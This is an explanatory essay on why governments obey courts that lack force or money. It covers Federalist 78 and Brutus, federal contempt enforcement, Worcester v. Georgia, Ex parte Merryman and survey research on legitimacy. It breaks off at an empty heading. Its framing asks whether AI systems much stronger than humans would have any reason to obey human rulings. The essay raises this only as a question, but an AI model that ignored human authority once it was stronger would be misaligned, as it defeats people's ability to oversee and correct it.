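# Courts without force or purse, and whether humans could referee among stronger AI systems

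## What courts can and cannot do to make a ruling obeyed

Courts command no army and raise no taxes, and the officers who carry out their rulings usually answer to another branch of government. Yet governments that lose in court mostly do what the judges require. This compliance is voluntary when the losing party could refuse and nobody stronger would compel it. Why powerful parties comply voluntarily is an old question about constitutional government, and it bears on the newer question of whether humans could settle disputes among artificial intelligence (AI) systems that had become much stronger than humans.

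The federal courts of the United States are a good starting point because Americans argued in print about their weakness before they existed, and the law now sets out in some detail who has to do what when a party disobeys.

### Hamilton and Brutus

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic account in *The Federalist 78*, written in 1788 as he campaigned for ratification of the proposed Constitution. He distinguished the branches of government by what each controls. The executive holds the sword, meaning the community's armed force. The legislature controls the purse, meaning public money, and writes the rules that set each citizen's rights and duties. The judiciary controls neither the sword nor the purse. It has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and it needs the executive's help even to put its judgments into effect.

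Hamilton inferred that the judiciary was by far the weakest branch and could never successfully attack the other two. Judges might occasionally oppress an individual, but acting alone they could not endanger the liberty of the people at large. The danger was a court that appeared independent but depended on the president or Congress. Hamilton wanted judges to hold office "during good behaviour", in effect for life, because the other branches could so easily overpower, frighten or influence them. Judges on short commissions would try to please whoever could reappoint them, whether the president, the legislature or the voters. He also argued that the law takes long study and that few able lawyers would give up a lucrative practice for a temporary seat.

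The same essay defends judicial review, the power of judges to refuse effect to a statute that conflicts with the constitution. Hamilton argued that legislators act on authority delegated by the people, so a statute that exceeds that authority is void. He thought courts should decide whether a statute does so because interpreting laws is their ordinary work. Judges already preferred the later of two conflicting statutes, and he argued that they must prefer the constitution to any statute because it comes from a higher authority. Hamilton denied that this placed judges above legislators, since it placed the people above both. Critics worried that judges would pass off their own wishes as the constitution's meaning. He answered that judges could do the same with any statute, so if the objection proved anything, it would prove that there should be no separate judges at all.

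How much help a court needs to void a law depends on what "void" means. Teaching American History's introduction to *Federalist 78* interprets the word narrowly, to mean that the law would not operate in a federal court. A judge can do that almost alone, because refusing to convict someone under a void statute happens inside the courtroom. An order to pay out money or release a prisoner is much easier to defy, because someone outside the courtroom has to carry it out.

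Life tenure may give a judge the courage to rule against a president, but it gives the president no reason to obey, and Hamilton's argument never fully supplies one. He came closest when he observed that legislators who expect the courts to resist an unjust bill will moderate it in advance. But this assumes that legislators already care whether the courts resist.

Hamilton was answering "Brutus", the pen name of an Anti-Federalist who opposed ratification in the *New York Journal* and feared that federal courts would be too powerful. In *Brutus XI* (January 1788), Brutus expected the courts to execute their own decisions "by officers subordinate to them". In March, *Brutus XV* argued that the judges would answer to nobody. No higher body could correct their errors, and nobody could remove them or cut their salaries for bad judgment or incompetence, because impeachment reached only crimes.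 The judges could also overturn a statute that conflicted with their reading of the Constitution, and the legislature could not correct that reading by passing another.

Brutus pointed out that English judges also held office during good behaviour, but that the House of Lords could reverse their decisions and Parliament could pass a new law to explain an old one. The English had adopted that tenure to protect judges from a hereditary king, and America had no king. Brutus accepted secure tenure for judges who were also properly accountable. Legislators who stretched the constitution would do so "at their peril", since voters could remove them, but he argued that the people would have no remedy against judges short of force. He predicted that precedents from private lawsuits, which the public would barely notice, would slowly expand national power until the state governments had withered away.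 According to the University of Louisville's *On the Judiciary*, Hamilton's later reply relied on impeachment, which Brutus had dismissed as too narrow.

Brutus asked who could overrule a judge, while Hamilton asked who would carry out the judge's decisions. A court can have the last word on the law and still depend on other people for every act that follows. The two men did contradict each other on whether the officers who execute judgments would belong to the courts or to the executive.

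### One order, from judgment to act

In early 2025 a group of states sued the Trump administration over a freeze on federal funding. On 31 January a federal district judge in Rhode Island issued a temporary restraining order barring the administration from enforcing the freeze against those states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. A temporary restraining order is a short-term command that prevents imminent harm while the judge considers a longer-lasting order.

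A court can declare a policy unlawful, pause it or annul it. These remedies apply to the policy, whereas an injunction binds the agency or official. A temporary restraining order is the shortest kind of injunction. The government risks a finding of contempt of court, meaning that it disobeyed an order, only if it disobeys an injunction. When an injunction requires payments, the judge depends on officials to release them.

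An agency that objects to an order can appeal and ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. Under Title 28 of the U.S. Code, Justice Department lawyers generally conduct federal agencies' lawsuits, under the direction of the Attorney General. Higher judges decide whether the order remains in force. Without a stay, the agency must still obey the order, even if it later proves mistaken. In the Rhode Island case, the appeals court denied a temporary stay on 11 February and allowed the government to drop the appeal three days later.

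The timing of a ruling can matter as much as its result. In a separate 2025 case over foreign aid, Chief Justice John Roberts stayed a lower court's decision shortly before the government's deadline to pay. The Supreme Court rejected the government's request a week later. By then the deadline had passed, and the justices told the district judge to clarify what the government still had to do, taking into account what was feasible.

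If the agency neither obeys nor wins a stay, the winning party can return to the same judge with a motion to enforce. The states did this in Rhode Island, and on 10 February the judge told the government to end any funding pause immediately. In March the court issued a preliminary injunction, which holds while a case remains open. On 4 April, after the states complained again, it granted another motion to enforce. These rulings restated the government's duty but carried no penalty, so the court still relied on the officials whom the states accused of disobeying. When the Congressional Research Service updated its account on 18 April 2025, the case was pending and the court had not taken the further steps that the law allows.

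To enforce an order through civil contempt, a judge can fine an agency, or fine or jail an individual official, until the order is carried out. Federal judges have sometimes held agencies in contempt but have rarely gone on to fine or jail anyone. Lawyers dispute whether such sanctions are limited by sovereign immunity, the government's protection against suits and penalties it has not consented to. NBC Philadelphia reports that under long-standing precedent, courts cannot hold a president in contempt.

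A court that fines an agency still depends on Congress, which appropriates the agency's money. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Supreme Court refused in 1865 to hear an appeal from the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government. The Court of Claims could not enforce its judgments because the Secretary of the Treasury could revise them. Congress now provides a continuing appropriation to pay judgments, but courts still depend on Congress to supply that money.

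Congress can withhold funds from an agency that disobeys a ruling, or forbid particular uses of them. Many such measures need new legislation, which requires either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress can also refuse to pass an appropriation. But it may not take the court's side. If it prefers the agency's reading of a statute, it can rewrite the statute or narrow the courts' jurisdiction over such disputes.

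Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. Unless the judge saw or heard the offence in court, it requires a prosecution and a trial. Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally requires the judge to ask a government attorney to bring the case, which again means the Justice Department. If the government declines, the judge must appoint another lawyer, though some critics think this violates the separation of powers.

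Even after a court convicts someone of criminal contempt, the president can pardon the offense. In *Ex parte Grossman* (1925), Philip Grossman had disobeyed an injunction against selling liquor during Prohibition, and a district court sentenced him to a fine and a year in prison. The president reduced the sentence to the fine, but the district court deemed the pardon ineffectual and locked him up again. The U.S. Supreme Court freed him and rejected the argument that such pardons would destroy the independence of the judiciary. President Trump later pardoned the former Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio for criminal contempt, the subject of the law-review note *A Blank Check*. Most lawyers assume that a pardon cannot lift civil contempt. *Pardoning Contempt*, a *Virginia Law Review* article, argues that this rule is less secure than it looks, because it rests on a remark in *Grossman* that the decision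 did not require, and the Supreme Court has never settled the point.

When enforcing a federal court's order requires an arrest, the United States Marshals Service makes it. The U.S. Code makes it the marshals' primary mission to "obey, execute, and enforce" the orders of the federal courts. It also makes the Service a bureau of the Justice Department, under the authority and direction of the Attorney General. The president appoints the Service's director and the marshal of each judicial district, with the Senate's consent, and can remove the marshals. The Service also has final authority over judges' security. Brutus correctly predicted that the law would oblige officers to carry out the courts' decisions, and Hamilton that the executive branch would employ those officers.

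The Justice Department could therefore tell the marshals not to jail an official, as the ABA Journal's *Could courts run out of options if federal officials defy court orders?* points out. Just Security's *When the Executive Defies the Judiciary* argues that such an instruction would be unlawful and that courts have other means, including disqualifying government lawyers and entering judgment for the other side by default. Courts may also be able to appoint people other than marshals, such as state police officers, to enforce an order. Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, adds personal fines, professional discipline and the loss of officials' legal immunity.

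These proposals come from advocates of strong judicial enforcement and differ in how much outside help they need. A default judgment needs almost none, but a government determined to disobey may ignore that ruling too. Court-appointed deputies could end up in an armed standoff with federal officers, a risk that Just Security concedes.

A president who defies a court needs helpers too, and any of them might refuse. The law professors Morrison and Pildes, quoted in the ABA Journal, argue that defiance is never a single decision. To keep it up, a president has to draw more and more officials, possibly including the marshals, into breaking the law.

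### Ways to disobey, and reasons to obey

Defiance is open refusal to obey a ruling. A century ago, the Supreme Court stayed the execution of Ed Johnson, a prisoner in Tennessee, but a mob lynched him anyway. The Court held the sheriff and five others in contempt in *United States v. Shipp*, the only contempt trial it has ever conducted.

Evasion means formally obeying a ruling while keeping it from having any effect. For example, an agency might announce the end of a funding freeze and then send every payment to a review with no closing date.

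The same imaginary agency might delay obeying by asking the judge for clarification, then for more time, and finally pay a clinic that had already closed for lack of money. Contempt works best against defiance, because the disobedience is plain. A judge who suspects evasion or delay must first decide whether the agency is acting in bad faith or having real difficulty complying.

At nearly every step the court needs backing, meaning that someone who holds force or money is willing to use it in support of a ruling. Theories of compliance try to explain why anyone would give that backing, or obey without it, and some of them borrow two ideas from game theory.

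In a coordination problem, each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Drivers care less about which side of the road they use than about all using the same one, so their shared expectations determine which side they use.

A focal point is an outcome that stands out, so that each party expects the others to settle on it. Two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it.

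One explanation is that courts are obeyed when the people who hold force and money choose to back them. Another is that the public believes the court has the right to decide, a belief known as legitimacy, and punishes a government that defies it. A third is that a ruling gives strong parties a focal point, and each complies because it expects the others to act on the ruling too.

In all three explanations, the source of obedience lies outside the court. If humans had to referee disputes among AI systems far stronger than themselves, would those systems have any reason to back a human ruling or to care whether humans thought defiance was wrong, and would they need a human verdict to coordinate with one another?

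## The view that courts win only when those with force back them

On a view scholars often call realist, a court ruling takes effect only when someone who commands force wants it to. Realists accept Hamilton's point that judges need the executive's help to carry out their judgments, but add that presidents and governors give that help for their own reasons, such as votes, allies or a policy they already favour. Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991), which relies heavily on the example of school desegregation, is the best-known modern argument along these lines.

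Governments obey most rulings, including many they dislike. A realist would say this is partly because most rulings require so little of a government that obeying is less trouble than refusing, and partly because judges can foresee a refusal. A prudent court that foresees one will look for a lawful way not to issue the order, such as finding that it lacks jurisdiction, the legal authority to hear the case. If the realist is right, a court's history should contain few open defeats, a fair number of quiet retreats, and victories that suit whoever commands the troops.

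### *Worcester v. Georgia*

The standard example is a case the Supreme Court decided in 1832. In a 1791 treaty, the United States had guaranteed the Cherokee Nation all the land the Cherokee had not ceded. Georgia wanted that land, especially after prospectors found gold there. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* recounts that the state annexed the territory, abolished the Cherokee government and courts, and began distributing the land to white citizens. Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, sided with Georgia. Stephen Breyer, then a Supreme Court justice, notes in The New Republic's *For Their Own Good* that Jackson withdrew federal troops from the gold fields at the governor's request.

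Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, was translating the Bible into Cherokee and advising Cherokee leaders on their legal rights. A new Georgia law required white people living in the Cherokee Nation to get a licence from the state and swear to support its laws. Worcester refused, and the Georgia Guard arrested him in March 1831. A state judge let him go because he was also the federal postmaster at New Echota, the Cherokee capital. The governor then persuaded the Jackson administration to dismiss him as postmaster, and in July the Guard arrested him again, along with ten others.

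In September a jury in Gwinnett County convicted the missionaries, and the court sentenced them to four years of hard labour. Nine of the eleven accepted pardons. Worcester and Elizur Butler, a physician, turned theirs down so that the Supreme Court could rule on the Georgia law.

The case reached the Supreme Court on a writ of error, which required the Georgia court to send its record for review. The clerk sent the record, but the state refused to send a lawyer. On 3 March 1832, Chief Justice John Marshall held in *Opinion of the Supreme Court of the United States* that the Cherokee Nation was a distinct community in which Georgia's laws had no force. The Constitution and the treaties left dealings with the Cherokee to the federal government alone. Georgia's statute and the conviction were therefore void. The vote was five to one, according to The Conversation.

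Two days later the Court issued its mandate, the formal order that puts a judgment into effect. It reversed the conviction, ended the prosecution and discharged Worcester. It also left the Gwinnett County court, which had imprisoned the men, to carry out the judgment and free them.

On 17 March the missionaries' lawyers presented the mandate to the court in Georgia, which refused to act on it. According to The New Republic, the court would not even record its refusal, although it let the lawyers swear a statement of what had happened. The lawyers then turned to the new governor, Wilson Lumpkin, who would not release the men or put his answer in writing.

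The prisoners' lawyers had no quick way to enforce the ruling. Under section 25 of the Judiciary Act of 1789, the Supreme Court had to send a reversed case back to the state court once before it could enforce the judgment itself. The lawyers therefore needed to return to the justices with proof of Georgia's refusal, and the next term did not open until January 1833. A federal judge could not order the prison to release the men in the meantime, because federal courts could not yet free people in state custody. Worcester and Butler spent those ten months in the penitentiary.

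The text of the Court's mandate survives at the end of the printed opinion, although some historians have claimed that the Court never issued one. DocsTeach's *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution* describes the document as an order to release both men. Berutti (1992), in *The Cherokee Cases*, makes the narrower claim that the justices deliberately omitted any order to the federal marshals because they expected Jackson to refuse. That would fit the realist view, but section 25 sent the case through the Georgia court first anyway, so the missing order is weak evidence that the justices omitted it for this reason.

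### What Jackson refused to do

Jackson probably never made the remark attributed to him on hearing of the decision, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it." Longaker (1956), in *Andrew Jackson and the Judiciary*, traces the line to a book that the newspaper editor Horace Greeley published in 1864, more than thirty years after the event. Greeley credited a former congressman from Massachusetts who had been in Washington at the time. The law professor Steve Vladeck (2025), in *Bonus 129*, adds that nobody recorded the remark at the time and that it would have made little sense. The case concerned a Georgia criminal statute, neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party, and the mandate required nothing of either.

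Jackson's real comment survives in a letter of 7 April 1832 to his friend John Coffee. He wrote that the Court's decision "has fell still born" and that the Court had found it could not make Georgia yield. Longaker prints more of the letter than most accounts do. Jackson added that if orders went out the next day, not one regiment of militia would march to save the Cherokee, and that if the Cherokee came to blows with the Georgians, the government would be too weak to protect them. Longaker takes this to mean that Jackson doubted whether the whole national government, and not just the Court, could coerce Georgia.

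Jackson also argued that a federal statute of 1802, which provided for the removal of intruders from Indian land, no longer applied once a state had extended its laws over that land. He further argued that the federal government could enforce its powers against individuals but not against a state. Longaker calls this reasoning largely "feeble rationalization" and looks for the explanation in Jackson's interests. Jackson wanted the Cherokee to move west of the Mississippi. He was running for re-election and needed the southern states. He also wanted Georgia on his side against South Carolina, where a movement to resist federal tariffs was growing. The movement's leaders hoped he would use force against Georgia and push it to join them.

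Longaker says Jackson defied the Court, while Vladeck says that description is inconsistent with the record. They disagree mainly about what counts as defiance. Georgia disobeyed a court order, but Jackson did not, because no court had ordered him to do anything. Still, his administration had cleared the way for Worcester's conviction by dismissing him as postmaster, and Jackson did not help the Court once it ruled. The Constitution also requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and Longaker thinks a president who wanted to enforce the ruling would have found a way.

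Realists think it hardly matters whether a president's conduct counts as "defiance," because he can defeat a ruling by withholding his backing, without breaking any order.

### How the missionaries got out

South Carolina changed the situation on 24 November 1832 by adopting an Ordinance of Nullification, which declared the federal tariff unenforceable within the state. The ordinance also barred appeals to the Supreme Court on the subject and threatened to punish anyone who tried to bring one. Georgia had been acting on much the same theory, that a state could decide which federal commands were valid.

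Jackson had tolerated the theory when Georgia used it against the Cherokee, but he would not let South Carolina use it against the federal government's revenue. On 10 December he proclaimed that no state could annul a federal law without destroying the Union, and he later supported a Force Bill giving federal officials more power to enforce the law. He also told South Carolina that its proper remedies were a constitutional amendment or a lawsuit in the federal courts. In doing so, as Longaker points out, he defended the Judiciary Act's provision for appeals from state courts. Worcester had used the same provision to reach the Supreme Court.

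Worcester could return to the Court in January, and Jackson had begun to say that he would carry out whatever it decided. *Cherokee Indian Cases*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Jackson convinced Governor Lumpkin to free Worcester in order to separate Georgia from the nullifiers. Friends of the governor visited the prison and offered an unconditional release if the missionaries dropped their case. The mission board that employed them advised them to accept.

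On 8 January 1833 Worcester told his lawyer to stop pursuing the case. He also wrote to Governor Lumpkin, adding that his principles had not changed. Lumpkin took this as an insult, so Worcester sent a second, humbler letter, and on 14 January Lumpkin ordered the two men's release.

The Conversation presents the Force Bill as the measure that removed any doubt about whether federal officials could free the missionaries. But the bill is unlikely to explain the pardon. Jackson sent Congress his special message on nullification on 16 January, two days after the release, and the bill became law only in March, so if force influenced Lumpkin, it was the prospect of force.

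The episode resembles an experiment, though not a clean one. Between March 1832 and January 1833 the judgment and the prisoners stayed the same, the president's interest changed, and Georgia gave way. But Jackson had also won re-election and had less need of Georgia's votes. The New Georgia Encyclopedia cites widespread public criticism of Georgia for imprisoning missionaries as another reason for the pardon. Georgia also never obeyed the ruling. Lumpkin released the men as an act of mercy after they had withdrawn their case, so the state did not have to concede anything and the Court did not face a second refusal.

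The Cherokee gained almost nothing. In December 1835 a group of perhaps 300 to 500, out of a nation of more than 17,000, met at New Echota and agreed to a treaty of removal. Almost everyone else protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. Jackson had written in 1832 that he could not get one regiment to march in the Cherokee's defence, but in 1838 the U.S. Army rounded them up and marched them to what is now Oklahoma. According to The Conversation, one in four died on the way.

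The New Republic cites the historian Charles Warren's judgment that the Court's authority, close to collapse in late 1832, was stronger than it had been in fifteen years when the justices reassembled in January 1833. Nobody had enforced its ruling, but the president had found that he needed a Supreme Court whose decisions bound the states.

### Lincoln and *Merryman*

In *Ex parte Merryman* (1861), the refusal came from the federal executive itself. In the first weeks of the Civil War, secessionists in Maryland burned railway bridges to keep Union troops from reaching Washington. President Abraham Lincoln authorised his generals to suspend the writ of habeas corpus along the troops' route. A judge uses this writ to make a jailer produce a prisoner and justify holding him. On 25 May, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland landowner and militia officer suspected of helping to destroy the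 bridges, and held him at Fort McHenry in Baltimore.

Merryman's lawyers went to Roger Taney, who had succeeded Marshall as chief justice. Acting alone, Taney ordered the fort's commander, General George Cadwalader, to bring the prisoner to court. Cadwalader sent an officer to say that the president had authorised him to suspend the writ, and asked for more time. Taney ordered a marshal to bring in Cadwalader for contempt. The marshal went to the fort, but the sentries would not let him through the gate.

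The marshal could legally have called on local citizens to help him, but Taney acknowledged that they would have faced a much stronger force and excused him from trying. Taney then wrote an opinion holding that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus and had a copy sent to Lincoln, leaving the president to decide what his duty required.

Lincoln did not comply. In July he told Congress that the rebels were resisting nearly all the laws in a third of the states, and asked whether he should let the government collapse for fear of violating one. He also denied that he had violated that law, since the Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus during a rebellion without saying who may order it. The army held Merryman for about seven weeks before handing him over to the civil authorities, who indicted him for treason but never tried him. In 1863 Congress passed a law authorising suspension.

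While working for Jackson, Taney had helped write the message vetoing a bill to recharter the national bank, in which Jackson claimed the right to judge constitutional questions for himself. In *Merryman*, Taney was the judge facing a president who exercised that independence. The case supports the realist view more directly than *Worcester* does, because the order was directed to an officer under the president's command, and the officer refused to obey it. But the order came from a single justice, in wartime, on a question the full Supreme Court had never settled.

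### Orders that courts did not issue

Open refusals like these are rare. Realists explain that judges usually anticipate them and avoid provoking them, and the Cherokee litigation had already provided an example.

In 1830 Georgia convicted a Cherokee man named Corn Tassel of murdering another Cherokee on Cherokee land. His lawyer, William Wirt, a former attorney general of the United States, appealed to the Supreme Court, which notified Georgia that it would review the case. The governor promised to use force to resist any interference. The legislature let the execution go ahead, and two days later Georgia hanged Corn Tassel.

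Wirt concluded that he could not rely on Georgia's courts. The Constitution lets the Supreme Court hear certain disputes between a state and a foreign state without a lower court hearing them first, so in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) he sued Georgia there. He asked for an injunction against enforcing Georgia's laws on Cherokee land. Wirt knew the justices worried that they could not enforce a ruling, and he spent much of his argument on that concern. He said they should not decline a case for that reason. They should assume that the president would do his duty, and public opinion would do the rest.

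The Court held that it had no jurisdiction. Marshall reasoned that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign state, so the constitutional provision did not cover them. He added that the injunction would require the Court to control Georgia's legislature and restrain its physical force, which might be too political a task for judges. He also said that the Court might be able to decide Cherokee land rights "in a proper case with proper parties".

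Berutti argues that Marshall gave up the Cherokee's claim to save the Supreme Court's power to review state courts, which a bill before Congress would have removed. But according to Longaker, a committee reported the bill favourably in January 1831 and legislators defeated it soon afterwards, while the Court did not rule until March. Fear that Georgia would refuse to obey is a better explanation, since the state had just hanged a man whose case was before the justices.

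Marshall's conduct also suggests that he was postponing the issue rather than abandoning it. He encouraged the two dissenting justices to publish their opinion in favour of the Cherokee, and a year later he ruled for Worcester. Ordering the release of two prisoners required much less of the Court than supervising a state legislature would have.

Marshall had faced a similar problem early in his career. Just before leaving office in 1801, President John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace in the District of Columbia, but nobody delivered the document confirming the appointment, and the new president, Thomas Jefferson, had it withheld. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order James Madison, the secretary of state, to hand it over. Madison did not send a lawyer to explain himself, and he seemed very likely to ignore an order.

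In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Marshall held that Marbury had a right to his commission and that the administration had wronged him. But he held that the statute allowing Marbury to bring this kind of case straight to the Supreme Court was unconstitutional, so the Court could not help him. Jefferson got the result he wanted and had nothing to disobey. Marshall established that the Court could strike down an act of Congress by refusing a power that Congress had tried to give the Court.

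The Court decided *Stuart v. Laird* six days later. In 1801 the outgoing Federalist Congress had created sixteen new circuit judges, all with life tenure. The next year Jefferson's supporters abolished their courts and made the Supreme Court justices travel the country to hear cases again. They also changed the Court's calendar, so that it did not sit for fourteen months. Many Federalists thought the repeal was unconstitutional because the Constitution protected the circuit judges from removal. Striking down the repeal would have meant telling a hostile president and Congress to restore sixteen of their opponents to office.

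The justices upheld the transfer of cases to the restored courts. They also held that they could sit on those courts, because justices had done so since 1789 without objection. They said nothing about the judges who had lost their posts, although Stuart's lawyer had raised the question. Marshall had decided the case in the lower court and took no part.

The justices did not admit in any of these cases that they feared being ignored, and their legal reasoning may have been sincere. Lawyers still argue over whether Marshall read the statute in *Marbury* correctly. The evidence for avoidance is that in every case the Court faced a government likely to defy it and found a legal ground that left the government no order to disobey.

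### What a compliance rate leaves out

If courts regularly avoid issuing orders they expect governments to disobey, the compliance rate will overstate how willing governments are to obey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court issues 100 orders against a government and the government obeys 95 of them, a compliance rate of 95%. Suppose also that in 20 other cases the law favoured an order, but the judges expected the government to refuse and found a reason not to issue it. If they were right about all 20, issuing those orders too would have lowered the rate to 95 out of 120, or about 79%.

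Even that figure overstates the court's power. Suppose the government had no strong objection to 90 of the orders and obeyed them all, but badly wanted to refuse the other 10 and obeyed 5. The 20 withheld orders belong with those 10, because the judges withheld them where they expected resistance. The government therefore wanted to refuse in 30 cases, and the court could have prevailed in at most 5 of them, or about 17%. A court's power over a government is its ability to make the government do what it otherwise would not, and the 95% rate measures very little of that.

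This is a selection effect, because the cases an observer can count differ systematically from those that never appear. The missing cases can also include wins for the court. Some governments drop an unlawful plan because their lawyers warn them they will lose. If this happened 30 times in the same ten years, the court prevailed 30 times without issuing an order, and the 95% leaves out those cases too. Hamilton expected legislators to moderate their bills in this way. Judges may also be too timid, and some of the 20 orders they withheld might have succeeded.

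The argument therefore shows only that a high compliance rate cannot prove that courts are strong, not that courts are weak. To judge their strength, a researcher would need to know how many orders judges withheld and how many plans governments dropped, and neither leaves much of a record.

### Why presidents may want strong courts

In *Political Foundations of Judicial Supremacy* (2007), the political scientist and legal scholar Keith Whittington disputes the view that executives help courts only reluctantly. He argues that American politicians have often accepted that the Supreme Court has the last word on the Constitution, even though they had the means to resist, because a strong court is frequently useful to them.

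National leaders can rely on judges to strike down the laws of states that resist national policy, so Congress doesn't have to fight each state separately. A president whose party is divided over a contentious issue can leave it to the courts and let the judges take the blame. A court can also break a deadlock that elected politicians have no interest in ending. In the 1950s many state legislatures gave rural voters far more seats than their numbers justified, and the legislators who benefited would not redraw the districts. The Kennedy administration urged the Supreme Court to let voters challenge the districts in federal court, and the Court agreed in *Baker v. Carr* (1962).

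Whittington expects a few presidents to fight the courts. These presidents come to power promising to remake the constitutional order, and they claim the authority to interpret the Constitution themselves. His examples include Jefferson, Jackson and Lincoln. Most presidents have weaker mandates and gain more from supporting the Court's authority than from attacking it.

Jackson is a hard test of this argument because we would expect him to oppose the Court, and in some ways he did. Yet Longaker finds that he never supported his allies' proposals to limit judges' terms or repeal the Judiciary Act, although he was popular enough that they would probably have passed with his help. When South Carolina challenged the tariff, he defended the federal courts. He thought little of Marshall's decisions, but a court that could overrule the states was useful to him.

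Whittington's argument amends the realist view more than it refutes it. He agrees that courts depend on politicians, but argues that politicians have a lasting reason to support them. A president who wants the states to obey the Supreme Court next year weakens his position if he ignores it this year, so he may obey an order he dislikes even when no one could make him. If Whittington is right, realists who look only at what the executive wants in a particular case will predict too much disobedience.

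But the incentive works only while a president expects to need the courts, and an emergency can make him care much more about the present, as when Lincoln was worried about losing Washington in May 1861. The incentive also does little for people whom no powerful politician needs, such as the Cherokee.

### What the view leaves unexplained

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so. Truman thought the decision badly wrong, and he believed a strike would endanger troops in the field. He commanded the armed forces and his officials controlled the mills, but he returned the mills the same day, and the steelworkers went on strike.

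A realist can reply that Truman must have had some interest in obeying, and perhaps he did. But if every act of obedience counts as proof that the executive wanted to obey, no evidence could count against the view. A fair test requires knowing beforehand what the person with force wants. Truman had shown that he wanted control of the mills when he seized them and defended the seizure in court.

*Worcester* is also hard for the realist to explain, because a prudent court would not have issued that order. Justice Joseph Story joined the decision despite telling his wife that Georgia would probably resist it and that he did not believe Jackson would interfere. Marshall wrote that judges could not choose which cases came before them and could not avoid the duty to decide, "however unpleasant". He had found a way to avoid it the year before, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Even Berutti,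 who sees political calculation almost everywhere in these cases, calls the Court's reason for ruling as it did a mystery.

The view also assumes that leaders can use the force they command. Jackson told Coffee that the militia would not march for the Cherokee. That may have been an excuse, but soldiers can refuse orders, as can the other helpers Morrison and Pildes describe. Tracing a court's power to the president's soldiers does not explain why the soldiers obey the president.

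## The view that public belief in courts makes defiance costly

Soldiers and officials usually obey because they think the person giving the order is entitled to give it. Many political scientists trace the power of courts to the same kind of belief, which they call legitimacy, but they have two different explanations of how it gives courts power.

Belief in a court can lead to obedience in two ways. It can act directly on whoever receives the order. An official who thinks the court has the right to decide will carry out a ruling she dislikes, even if nobody would find out that she had refused. Belief can also act indirectly, through voters. A government with no respect for judges may still obey them if it expects that enough voters believe in the court and would punish defiance.

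The two explanations give different predictions for rulings the public doesn't notice. Officials who believe in the court will carry out an obscure ruling as readily as a famous one, but a government that fears only the voters will neglect the obscure one.

Truman's return of the steel mills looks more like the act of a president who himself believed in the courts' authority. He had announced in March 1952, shortly before he seized the mills, that he would not run for re-election, so voters could no longer punish him personally. But they could still punish his party, and the ruling was front-page news, so fear of voters may have played some part.

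### Obeying because the court has the right to decide

The psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known research on direct belief. In the spring of 1984 he surveyed 1,575 randomly chosen residents of Chicago by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked what they thought of the police and the courts, whether they had recently dealt with either, and how far they obeyed the law in everyday life. The second round let him check whether people who changed their view of the authorities also changed their behaviour.

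Tyler compared three reasons for obeying the law: the risk of punishment, the belief that a law is morally right, and the belief that the authorities are legitimate. In *Obeying the Law in America*, a later summary of his work, he reports that legitimacy and morality both influenced compliance. Morality is of limited use to a court because it leads people to obey the laws they agree with, and many Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking rules. Legitimacy can lead people to obey even when they disagree, which is what a court needs from the losing side.

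Tyler traces legitimacy largely to fair procedure. Even when they lose, people care whether they could present their side, whether the judge was neutral and whether officials treated them with respect. Every lawsuit has a loser, so a court that earned loyalty only by pleasing people would lose some of it with each judgment. A fair hearing gives the loser a reason to keep accepting the court's authority. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that threats of punishment can weaken people's own commitment to the rules. If they are right, a court that relied heavily on punishing people for contempt might lose some of the obedience they now give voluntarily.

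Tyler asked ordinary residents to report their own behaviour under everyday laws. A government has much more at stake in a constitutional case than a driver has in a parking ticket. His findings apply most plausibly to the clerks, lawyers and marshals whose help a defiant president would need. If enough of them think the court is entitled to decide, the president will face the refusals that Morrison and Pildes describe. But these officials may also think the president is entitled to command them, and Tyler's surveys do not show which belief they would act on.

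### Loyalty that outlasts an unwelcome ruling

Voters will protect a court only if they value it even when it rules against them. The political scientist David Easton called this lasting loyalty to an institution diffuse support, and distinguished it from specific support, which is satisfaction with what the institution is doing now.

Early surveys did not separate specific support from diffuse support well. *A Structural Model of Specific and Diffuse Support* reviews the work of Murphy and Tanenhaus, who tried to measure diffuse support by asking how well the Supreme Court did its job and whether it got too mixed up in politics. Easton objected that such questions were about performance. In 1992, Gregory Caldeira and James Gibson looked instead at whether people would tolerate fundamental changes to the Court. Someone who dislikes most of its recent decisions but would fight a plan to abolish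 it has low specific support and high diffuse support.

The US Supreme Court's job approval fell to a record low of 40% in September 2021 and stayed near that level for the next two years, according to Gallup figures cited in *Executives Strike Back* (Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming, 2024). By then, 62% of Republicans but only 17% of Democrats approved of the Court's work. Gibson and Nelson, in *Change in institutional support for the US supreme court*, caution that a drop in job approval may not be a drop in legitimacy. On the conventional theory, a court has a "reservoir of goodwill" that keeps annoyance at its rulings from turning into disloyalty.

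*Bush v. Gore* (2000) severely tested public support for the Supreme Court. The Court stopped a recount in Florida, settling the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush. *Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?* uses a national survey from January 2001 to study whether the Court could win acceptance for such an unpopular decision. Earlier research had suggested that courts can sometimes do this. Diffuse support for the Court did not collapse in 2001 and may have risen slightly.

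The Court may have had less goodwill to draw on by the 2020 election. *Can the Supreme Court Generate Public Acceptance of Election Rulings?* reports four national survey experiments from October to December of that year, and argues that political leaders had damaged the Court's ability to win acceptance for an election ruling before it had acted. Other researchers have found that a run of unwelcome decisions can also lower diffuse support. *Dobbs* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, changed people's attitudes to the Court more than the conventional theory would suggest.

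### Vanberg's calculation

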